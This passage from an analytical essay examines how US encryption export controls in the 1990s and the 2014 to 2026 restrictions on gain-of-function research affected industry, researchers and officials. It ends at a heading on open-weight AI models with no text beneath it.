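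Exemption did not guarantee quick approval. One American technology company applied to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials said approval would be a formality, but more than a year later the company still had no licence. A US bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

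### Which companies gained ground?

The largest American software companies kept their lead. The Commerce Department and the NSA studied the market in 1995 and released the results the following January. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told a Senate committee that the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, in America and abroad, came from American companies (Reinsch 1996, *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*). He said the controls' effect on these companies had been "minimal so far". Their customers did not choose a spreadsheet or word processor for its encryption.

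Companies that specialised in security did worse. A 40-bit version of a product bought only for security was hardly worth selling, so many of these companies sold only in the United States. British, German and Israeli firms competed for customers abroad. Markets for security products tended to be national anyway, partly because other countries had their own export controls, so American specialists would not have won all of these sales even without the restriction.

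Security specialists and large general software companies faced the same rules at the same time, so comparing them is more informative than looking at the overall American market share. The controls apparently hurt the specialists and left the large companies mostly unharmed. That would favour incumbents, because a general software company could add security features later, while a specialist that had never sold abroad had to build its foreign business from nothing.

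The evidence behind the study is thin, however. Commerce sent questionnaires to about 200 firms and only 36 replied. Reinsch concluded that many companies would not or could not quantify the effects. The NSA, which wanted to keep the controls, tested 28 of the foreign products and found some less secure than advertised, according to a press release in FAS's *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. But customers couldn't tell the difference, and some chose a foreign product because it was labeled as having stronger encryption.

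The licensing system was particularly difficult for small firms. A National Research Council committee found that large companies had lawyers and experience to help them with it, while small new firms had neither. The committee thought these new firms were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. One would expect this from a fixed cost of compliance, but the committee relied on testimony and did not count firms that had closed or dropped a product. One company told the committee that it had removed all encryption features from a product, including those that only checked a user's identity. The rules exempted such features, but the company either didn't know this or didn't trust the exemption.

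Trade groups offered large estimates of lost sales. One said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though the lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year. Lost sales are hard to measure partly because nobody can say how much of a program's price to count when a customer rejects it over one weak feature. A foreign customer who expects licensing trouble may also never contact an American seller, so nobody records the lost sale.

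### How much did foreign competitors gain?

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999), a survey by researchers at George Washington University and a security company, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Japan's total had risen from 6 to 18. Some foreign firms advertised the difference in export rules, such as Cybernetica in Estonia, which promised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions."

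Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the study, which is a reason to examine its method closely. The researchers requested information through internet mailing lists, read trade publications and searched the web. They therefore counted each product offered for sale equally, however many customers it had, and did not measure sales or use.

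The survey also can't show that the controls caused the growth in foreign products. The researchers did not update their 1997 count of 963 American products, but they expected it had risen too. Internet use was growing quickly everywhere, so foreign firms would probably have launched many of these products without the controls. To separate the two causes, one would need to know whether foreign products grew faster than American ones, and whether the difference was largest where American exporters faced the tightest limits.

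Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equal in quality on average, but Commerce maintained that American encryption was better on the whole. When the National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey, it found several foreign products with serious faults, such as one that accepted a single-character password. It added that it had no reason to think American specialist products were more secure.

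The best evidence that the controls harmed American business comes from Brokat, a German company. A working group that advised the government on encryption exports reported in September 1998 that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier and now had 250 employees. It had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. According to the working group, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market and enough American customers to justify a 20-person office in the United States.

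Brokat sold to banks, even though banks had the most generous exemption from the controls. It could probably do so because the banks' own customers used ordinary browsers, which were general-purpose products and therefore had weak encryption when sold abroad. The Commerce Department freed exports of home-banking software in May 1997, but by then Brokat had been in business for about three years. It had used encryption to get its first customers and then sold them other software, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. A late exemption therefore could not simply restore the lost business.

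The working group did not say how it had calculated Brokat's market share, and most of its members came from industry. One successful firm is weak evidence about a whole market. Still, the example doesn't fit the simple claim that restrictions entrench whoever is ahead. American companies were ahead, their government restricted them, and a foreign newcomer took some of their business. The controls favoured large firms over small ones within the United States, and foreign firms over American ones in at least a few markets abroad.

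### What officials gained

It is clearer that the controls gave officials power over companies' products than that they helped any company gain market share. According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant both to delay the spread of encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. To export a product, a company had to show the NSA how it worked, often before it was finished. If the NSA objected, the company usually changed the design.

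The NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, told Congress in July 1999 that the reviews had given the agency "valuable insight" into what companies were exporting, to whom and for what purpose (House Committee on Armed Services, *U.S. Encryption Policy*, 1999).

Commerce's figures give the impression of a lenient system.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
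|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (nine months) | 1,488 | 1,075 | 20 | 97 |
| 1998 | 1,753 | 1,575 | 13 | 165 |
| 1999 | 1,749 | 1,517 | 20 | 212 |

The remaining 296 applications from 1997 were still pending at the end of the fiscal year. In 1998 and 1999, officials denied about 1 percent of applications.

But companies had told the National Research Council that they didn't apply when officials had informally warned them to expect a refusal. Denials may also not have been the main obstacle. In the 1998 figures, the 13 applications that Commerce denied were worth about $2 million, while those it returned without action were worth $378 million. Commerce doesn't say why it returned them, and some may have been incomplete or unnecessary.

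Some companies feared retaliation. Several gave the committee evidence only in confidence, because they worried that public criticism might harm their next application. Others did business with the Defense Department and feared losing contracts. The committee therefore warned the government not to mistake companies' silence for support. It did not report a proven case of retaliation, and a few companies said they were fairly comfortable with the system.

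The official regulations did not even include the technical requirements 40-bit products had to meet to take the easy route. The State Department had published those requirements in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

### Weaker security at home

The controls were meant for foreigners, but they also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Diffie and Landau explain this by the economics of software. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, so they needed products they could export. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else would have cost more in sales and support, and the two versions would have had to work with each other. The weak version would also have reminded foreign customers that they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

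Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption, but the version it offered for download had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans had the downloaded version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it with stronger encryption, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

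Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. No law limited encryption inside the United States, and Congress was unlikely to pass one. The FBI did not acknowledge this motive, but it told the National Research Council that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States. Because the FBI supported the controls, its statement is strong evidence that they affected Americans.

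It is harder to say how much stronger American products would have been without the controls. Few people anywhere used encryption in the mid-1990s, and most buyers didn't ask for it. With enough demand at home, more companies would have paid for a separate, stronger version for the American market. The committee attributed the low use to both the controls and a lack of concern about security.

The export controls also affected researchers. Kerberos, a free program that checked the identity of people logging in to a network, was subject to the controls because it could also encrypt their data. To stay within the law, most sites that distributed it removed all its encryption code, including the parts it needed to check identities, so defenders lost a security tool.

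Many web servers still accepted weak "export-grade" encryption 15 years after companies had stopped needing it. The 1992 terms limited the key that scrambled the data to 40 bits, and the public key that two computers use to agree on that key to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones to be equally strong.) Software makers built these export-grade options into both browsers and web servers.

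In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. In both, an attacker who can intercept traffic between a browser and a website tricks them into using an export-grade key and then breaks it. When FREAK became public in March, internet scans suggested that more than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted still accepted the weak keys. The Logjam researchers needed a week of computing to prepare, after which they could break a connection in about a minute. They estimated that they could compromise connections to 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

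These figures count the sites that were exposed, not those that were attacked. The companies that left obsolete options switched on are also partly to blame. But the options existed because of the export rules, and they endangered users long after the government wrote those rules.

### What did the delay protect?

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably shrink, but they wanted to slow the loss. The government's case for export controls therefore did not depend on keeping strong encryption from foreigners forever.

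Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre made the same argument to the House Armed Services Committee in July 1999. He recalled being asked whether he was just trying to hold back a rising tide of technical progress. He agreed that he was, but said he was "trying to keep it from becoming a tidal wave". The United States had just finished an 11-week air campaign over Kosovo, and Hamre said that difficulty intercepting the enemy's communications had significantly affected American forces. McNamara told the committee that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted and that suddenly lifting the controls could quickly cut off important intelligence.

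The National Research Council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because they clearly limited sales by American companies, which made a large share of the world's software, and few foreign companies offered programs with encryption built in. People could get strong encryption from the internet, but most didn't bother to find it, install it and persuade their contacts to do the same.

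In 1994 Bruce Schneier published *Applied Cryptography*, a book with the code for several ciphers printed in it. The State Department allowed exports of the book but not of a disk containing the same code, a decision that many people found ridiculous. Critics objected that terrorists could simply type in the code. The committee answered that retyping it took effort and could introduce mistakes, and that a policy of denial works by putting several small obstacles in an opponent's way.

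The export controls worked best against people who didn't care much about secrecy. Major powers made their own ciphers, which American rules could not affect, and some governments of interest to the NSA already used encryption that nobody could break. Hostile states were also the least likely to worry about pirating American software. The controls probably preserved a great deal of routine intelligence from companies, smaller governments and careless officials, but much less from the most capable adversaries.

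The value of that intelligence is secret, and no public source compares what the NSA learned because of the delay with what American companies lost to thieves and spies because of weak encryption. The committee's cleared members had access to classified briefings, and it still concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually and freeing exports of DES, but not abolishing the controls. That judgement is probably the best available, since the committee had heard both sides' evidence and most of its members had no products to sell.

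### Why the controls ended

Controls on encryption hardware worked much like controls on other equipment, but anyone could copy software and send it abroad over a telephone line. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone else posted it on the internet, and it spread around the world. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations in 1993 but dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

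PGP showed that a determined user anywhere could get strong encryption. The National Research Council thought officials worried less about such users than about PGP becoming popular. Two copies abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might. Free software later made such wide use more likely. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls assumed an identifiable company selling finished products and made little sense for programs written by volunteers in many countries. If an American group left the encryption out of an open-source program, foreign programmers could easily add it.

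Two lawsuits challenged the controls as censorship. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish a cipher he had written. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court held that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but it never did. The government issued new rules and asked the court to treat the matter as settled.

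Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. He lost at first, but in April 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech and let his case continue. The government had already relaxed the rules by then, so Junger's victory can't have caused the change, though Bernstein's might have contributed to it. Diffie and Landau believe officials feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code. But both cases concerned code that people publish for others to read, and even a complete victory might have left the controls on finished commercial products in place.

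Congress threatened the controls more directly. From 1996, members introduced bills to free encryption exports, as companies and privacy groups lobbied against the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. For several years the bills had too few supporters to overcome a presidential veto. In 1997 the House Armed Services Committee voted 45 to 1 to keep some controls.

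By 1999 opinion was shifting. On 10 June Senator John Kerry, who had favoured caution, announced that he had changed his mind, citing the George Washington University survey reported in that morning's *New York Times* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 1999). He argued that controls could not stop the spread of encryption and put American software companies at a disadvantage. The survey had counted 805 encryption products but contained no evidence that many people used them.

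That summer a bill to free most exports got through five House committees, though the Congressional Research Service notes that two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, approved much more restrictive versions. Diffie and Landau say the bill was on its way to a vote when the administration gave in, which makes its prospects sound better than they were. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would change the rules itself. Gore was running for president, and Diffie and Landau point out that he needed support from Silicon Valley. By acting first, the administration also avoided a law that would have limited its power to tighten the rules again.

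The government had its own reasons to relax the controls. The military wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies built strong encryption into it. Diffie and Landau also think the intelligence agencies had lost interest. Officials had publicly justified the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals had come to suit the police, who want to read a particular suspect's messages with a court order. The NSA wanted to search large amounts of foreign traffic unnoticed, and key recovery did little to help with that.

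No single cause explains the timing. PGP had been available for most of the decade, and the number of foreign encryption products had been increasing for years. But in the late 1990s, online shopping and banking gave millions of ordinary people a use for encryption and gave large companies a reason to lobby for it. Those companies had tolerated 40-bit keys when few of their customers cared.

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to almost anyone after a single technical review. The government had 30 days to finish the review, after which a company that had heard nothing could start selling. Sales to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. Products for protecting large communications networks still needed a licence for sale to many government customers, which preserved some of the NSA's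 access to national telephone systems.

European governments went further in June 2000 and ended controls on exports among themselves and to close trading partners. In 1998 the Clinton administration had persuaded 32 other countries to accept limits on mass-market encryption. Many Europeans then learned of Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, and suspected that it was used for commercial spying. After that, European governments were less willing to follow the administration's lead. Their decision to end the controls would have put American companies at a disadvantage again, so in July the administration announced similar terms for exports to Europe and a few other countries.

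A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

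## What did the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding do?

From October 2014 until December 2017, the US government withheld new funding from research that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause restricted government funding, whereas the encryption rules limited what American companies could sell abroad.

Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so the term covers a lot of harmless work. The dispute was about experiments that might produce a virus able to start a pandemic.

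### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. By late 2011, two laboratories had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. The teams were looking for genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

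Both teams sent their results to journals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), US officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board could not block publication, but it advised the journals to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it changed its mind and supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse.

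In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments with H5N1 for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then set special conditions for funding this work. For example, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, had to approve each project.

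Epstein considers the condition about natural evolution the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If nature is very unlikely to produce a virus, studying it offers little protection, and the main way it could cause an outbreak is by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

### What the pause covered

Government laboratories reported several safety failures in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been killed, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but they happened at some of the country's leading laboratories, which made it harder to trust assurances about riskier work.

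The scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. Scientists for Science, a group that included Kawaoka and Fouchier, answered that such research was essential and could be done safely.

The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014. According to the announcement, it applied to experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could still study natural strains of all three viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. According to a U.S. Government FAQ published that November, the pause also did not cover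 computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

The pause affected projects differently depending on how they were funded. The government released no new money for the experiments covered and stopped those it was already paying for under contract. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily and encouraged scientists with other funding to do the same. Officials could set conditions on federal money, but Epstein explains that they would have needed legal authority from Congress to restrict research that others paid for. A company, foundation or foreign government could therefore legally continue the same experiments.

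The pause still reached some laboratories abroad, because American money did. The health department had funded both ferret projects, including the Dutch one.

### Who was exempted?

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and wrote to the scientists in charge. A researcher who wanted an exemption had to start with the official handling the grant or contract. Staff passed cases they thought strong enough to the head of the funding agency, who could grant an exemption only after finding in writing that the work was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Epstein stresses the word "urgently", since necessary work that could wait for the new policy did not qualify.

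When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had originally halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The exemption was supposed to be narrow, but it covered nearly half of the halted projects.

The wording of the pause explains some of this. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test drugs on it. Mice are mammals, so a rule about harm to mammals could cover this routine work even if the altered virus was no more dangerous to people. Exempting such work would correct a badly worded rule and need not involve favouritism. But the agency that had chosen to fund a project also decided whether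 to exempt it, and the government published no general standard for what counted as urgent.

### Three years of review

The government planned to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two symposia. NIH commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered a study of risks and benefits in April 2016.

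A study of this kind has to estimate how likely an accident, theft or deliberate release is and how many people might fall ill. It must weigh these risks against benefits such as earlier warning of a pandemic or faster vaccine development, and assess whether a safer experiment would also provide them. Both the risks and the benefits are uncertain, because laboratory accidents are rare and the benefits of basic research are hard to foresee. Scientists for Science had raised this objection before the study began.

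The NSABB used the study in its May 2016 recommendations. It proposed defining risky research by the virus an experiment would produce instead of by a list of viruses. An experiment would need special review if the result was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The experiment could start with any pathogen, even one harmless to humans.

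The health department adopted rules along these lines in December 2017 and ended the pause for its own research. The new rules exempted surveillance and vaccine development, even when the work made a virus more dangerous, although the NSABB had wanted no automatic exemptions. No other department set up its own review process, so the pause technically continued for them.

Over the next seven years the health department reviewed only four projects, according to Epstein.

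| Year of submission | Project | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | two projects that the pause had frozen | approved after changes to lower the risks and increase the benefits |
| 2019 | one project, partly on enhanced viruses | funded without that part |
| 2024 | one project, mainly on enhanced viruses | not approved |

Epstein says this number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety staff at American research institutions, 63 of 361 respondents, or about 17 percent, said their institution did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same place, but the answers still suggest dozens of institutions. Epstein thinks the respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or the review may have missed most of the research it was meant to catch, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

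### Did a few laboratories gain control?

The two projects approved in 2018 belonged to Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute. The only two teams to win full approval were therefore leaders in the field before any restriction began. The health department did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from press reports in February 2019.

The two approvals look like entrenchment, but they are too few to establish it. Few laboratories had done such experiments, so the first applicants were likely to be well known. They also had the secure buildings and experienced staff that the rules required. The health department reviewed too few projects for anyone to compare these applicants with less established teams whose proposals were equally safe, and nobody has counted the scientists who never applied.

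Many projects appear to have dropped out of the public record. If the pause halted 21 projects and NIH exempted ten, 11 remained frozen. Two of those went through the new review. No public account tracks each of the other nine. They may have fallen outside the narrower definition, run out of money, or continued in a safer form, and these outcomes would have very different implications for competition.

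CSET's survey is the broadest measurement of the research itself. Schuerger and colleagues trained a program to search PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical records, for studies that made pathogens more or less able to cause disease. They found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022, and experts checked a sample of 488 in detail. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 53 percent of the papers and those at Chinese institutions to 21 percent, with some papers counted for both countries. About two thirds involved more than one institution.

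These figures describe a large, international field, but they can't show how the pause affected it. They combine the years before, during and after the pause, and include bacteria, fungi and many viruses that the pause didn't cover. Nearly twice as many studies weakened a pathogen as strengthened one. Only about 2 percent infected ferrets, which would be around 140 papers in 22 years, and many of those probably had nothing to do with making a virus more transmissible. Even if the pause had ended all research like Kawaoka's and Fouchier's, the totals might hardly have changed.

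A proper test of whether the work moved would compare how many papers on enhanced influenza, SARS and MERS viruses federally funded laboratories and other laboratories published each year before and after October 2014. If the work had moved abroad, foreign laboratories without American money would have published more while American ones published less. CSET's study does not make this comparison, and it would also miss much of any move to private funders because companies often keep their results secret.

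So there is no good measurement of whether the affected research shrank, moved abroad or found private money. China's share of the papers doesn't show whether research moved there, because Chinese science was growing quickly for many other reasons.

The growth in officials' power is easier to see. NIH decided which projects the rules covered, and its decisions could be hard to predict. How the agency interpreted the definition of covered research could matter more to a laboratory that depends on NIH than the definition itself. For example, NIH had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that gave a bat coronavirus spike proteins from other coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with human receptors. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied, but it required the laboratory to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as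 well as the original. At a hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, argued about whether this was gain-of-function research. Epstein thinks they were using different definitions and that NIH was entitled to make its judgement. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes Covid to have produced it.

Schuerger and colleagues also surveyed scientists about the dispute and concluded that some might avoid speaking publicly about their work for fear of losing funding. Software companies had similar worries about criticising the encryption controls.

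### A better measurement from the select-agent laws

The United States also restricts research on select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and that restriction has left better evidence. In 1995 a man with links to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory. No law stopped him from owning them. Congress responded with rules on transfers of select agents (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). After anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001, two further laws required laboratories that possessed select agents to register and their staff to pass security checks. By the end of 2012 more than 400 facilities had registered.

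These laws restrict who may handle a pathogen, regardless of who funds the research. In that respect they are stricter than the 2014 pause, but they let approved people continue their experiments.

In 2010 a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of the laws' effects. The team compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and newcomers, and mapped which organisations published together. If the laws had concentrated the field, a few approved institutions should have become gatekeepers that others had to work with.

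After 2002, more organisations worked on each of the two select agents, and they collaborated more. Neither field became centred on a few institutions. However, authors entered and left select-agent research at a higher rate, a change not seen in *Klebsiella* research.

The largest negative effect was the higher cost of research. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports, citing Casman, that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million of funding before 2002 and only three afterwards. The cost per paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. The cost per Ebola paper roughly doubled. Researchers complained about spending money on guards, cameras and walls, and some said paperwork had doubled the time their projects took. They had to record the volume of liquid they moved between containers in the same laboratory.

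Morse, who helped design the first set of rules, doubts that they alone explain this increase. The government sharply increased its spending on research on biological weapons at the same time. New buildings and newly trained scientists take years to produce papers, and some may never produce any. The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for this, because research on that bacterium did not get the same sudden increase in funding.

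The extra money also makes the result on concentration harder to interpret, because it drew new institutions into the field and may have hidden whether the rules tended to drive small ones out. The 2014 pause brought no such money, so its effect could have been different. Even so, Casman's study is the only one of these that directly measured whether a restriction on dangerous biology produced gatekeepers, and it found none.

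International work suffered in some areas. American scientists published less with foreign colleagues on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, but more on Ebola. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had caught Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan and died. She also said that new staff needed six to nine months to get into a high-security laboratory, compared with about one month in 1998.

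Burdens like these tend to last. *Trimming tiers* reports that the government has changed its list of the most tightly controlled select agents only twice, adding one agent each time. The government has published no criteria for removing a pathogen from the list. Berger (2018) collected examples of less visible burdens, such as abandoned projects and lost chances to train young scientists, from institutions subject to these rules and those on dual-use research.

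### What did researchers lose, and was it worth much?

Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the 2014 pause surprised many virologists and left them unsure how to proceed. They objected mainly to its scope, because scientists had to stop any experiment "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, but they run experiments because they don't know the results. This difficulty is common. Schuerger and colleagues found that 29 percent of the papers they surveyed reported both stronger and weaker pathogens.

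Epstein accepts the problem but considers it unavoidable, because a rule that applied only after an experiment had succeeded would come too late. The government later defined the phrase more precisely, to mean that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded results that were possible but very unlikely.

Virologists also worried that the pause would disrupt surveillance, which means collecting flu viruses and judging which ones threaten people. Officials said surveillance should continue unless researchers made the samples more dangerous by altering them. That protected collection and genetic sequencing, but not experiments to find out which mutations would make a natural strain spread better, which was the purpose Kawaoka and Fouchier had given for their work. No one has published a count of the surveillance projects that stopped or shown whether health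 officials missed a warning as a result.

The pause partly affected vaccine research, though less than the general debate might suggest. In CSET's survey, 13 percent of papers on work that only strengthened a pathogen dealt directly with vaccines, compared with 35 percent of papers on work that only weakened one. Basic research may help vaccine makers later, so the 13 percent figure probably understates how much work that strengthens pathogens contributes to vaccines.

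Critics of the research replied that its practical benefits were small and that society was bearing a risk it had never agreed to. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news". Epstein makes a more limited argument. He thinks fundamental research should not normally have to prove its benefits in advance, because usually only money and effort are at stake. But when an accident could start a pandemic, he wants specific benefits identified before an experiment goes ahead, because the promise that knowledge may someday be useful could justify almost any experiment.

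His argument is persuasive for the few experiments that could produce a virus that spreads widely among people, but it doesn't justify stopping a project to adapt a virus to mice for a drug test. The 2014 pause applied to both kinds of work until a project received an exemption. The 2017 rules distinguished between them better.

Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident. Even if it had started earlier, it would not have prevented the accidents that led to it, because they involved ordinary stocks of dangerous pathogens. The government responded to those accidents with separate safety reviews, and asked its laboratories to stop work temporarily and check their procedures.

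### A broader ban in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration published a new policy in May 2024 that combined the earlier rules and removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. To Epstein's surprise, it also dropped the No Blue Sky principle. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump used an executive order to direct agencies to stop or suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write stricter rules. On 7 May and again on 18 June, NIH issued instructions to the scientists it funded (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

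The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about twice as many as in 2014. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other projects studied antibodies.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much broader than the pause, covering any pathogen or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts, resistance to useful drugs, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules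 are mirror images of those in natural life.

| | 2014 pause | 2017 rules | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | influenza, SARS, MERS | any that could become a pandemic threat to people | any harmful to people, animals or plants |
| Effect | no new federal money | special review before funding | ban, with review of borderline projects |
| Who decides | head of the funding agency | health department | funding agency, after advice from one national board |
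| Privately funded research | voluntary pause | not covered | not banned, but some must be reported |

The words "serious consequences" limit the ban but leave a lot to judgement. CSET describes researchers who grew a herpes virus until it resisted a common drug, to learn why treatments sometimes fail. That experiment produces one of the seven outcomes, so whether the government could fund it would depend on how much harm reviewers thought the virus might do to society if it escaped.

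CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer spending on safer buildings and better training. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, found similar worries among infectious disease experts. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy seemed intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

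Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2014 pause and has long supported stricter control, was also uneasy about the new policy. He thought it was so unclear that officials might apply it too loosely or too strictly.

The policy does fix one weakness of the earlier system by sending borderline projects for review to a single national board, separate from the agency that wants to fund the research. The government must publish the members' names, and the board must report each year on its recommendations. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or when the research is critical to national security. The policy gives scientists no right to appeal a refusal.

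Compliance could be easier for large universities. Every institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must set up its own review body with at least five qualified members, appoint a responsible official and train its researchers each year. A violation can cost an institution its current grants and up to five years of new ones. A big medical school can find five qualified people on its staff more easily than a small college, which may decide that one infectious-disease laboratory isn't worth the risk. This is a prediction, since institutions have until January 2027 to comply.

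The policy also bans federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern". In CSET's survey, American researchers worked with Chinese institutions more often than with those of any other foreign country, so the ban could end many partnerships if it covers China. It might slow Chinese laboratories that relied on American money, but those with their own funding can continue.

The 2025 suspensions remain in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review system. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, which would have made it due on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days.

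Private research remains the largest gap. A complete ban would require a new law, according to the policy, which only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in new rules for checking orders of synthetic DNA. Institutions that receive federal money must now report to the government each year on dangerous or borderline experiments they run with nonfederal money. Officials could use these reports to see whether such research is moving to private funders, but the public may not find out, because officials will treat the information as confidential business information where appropriate.

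## How long does a restriction hold before open-weight models catch up?

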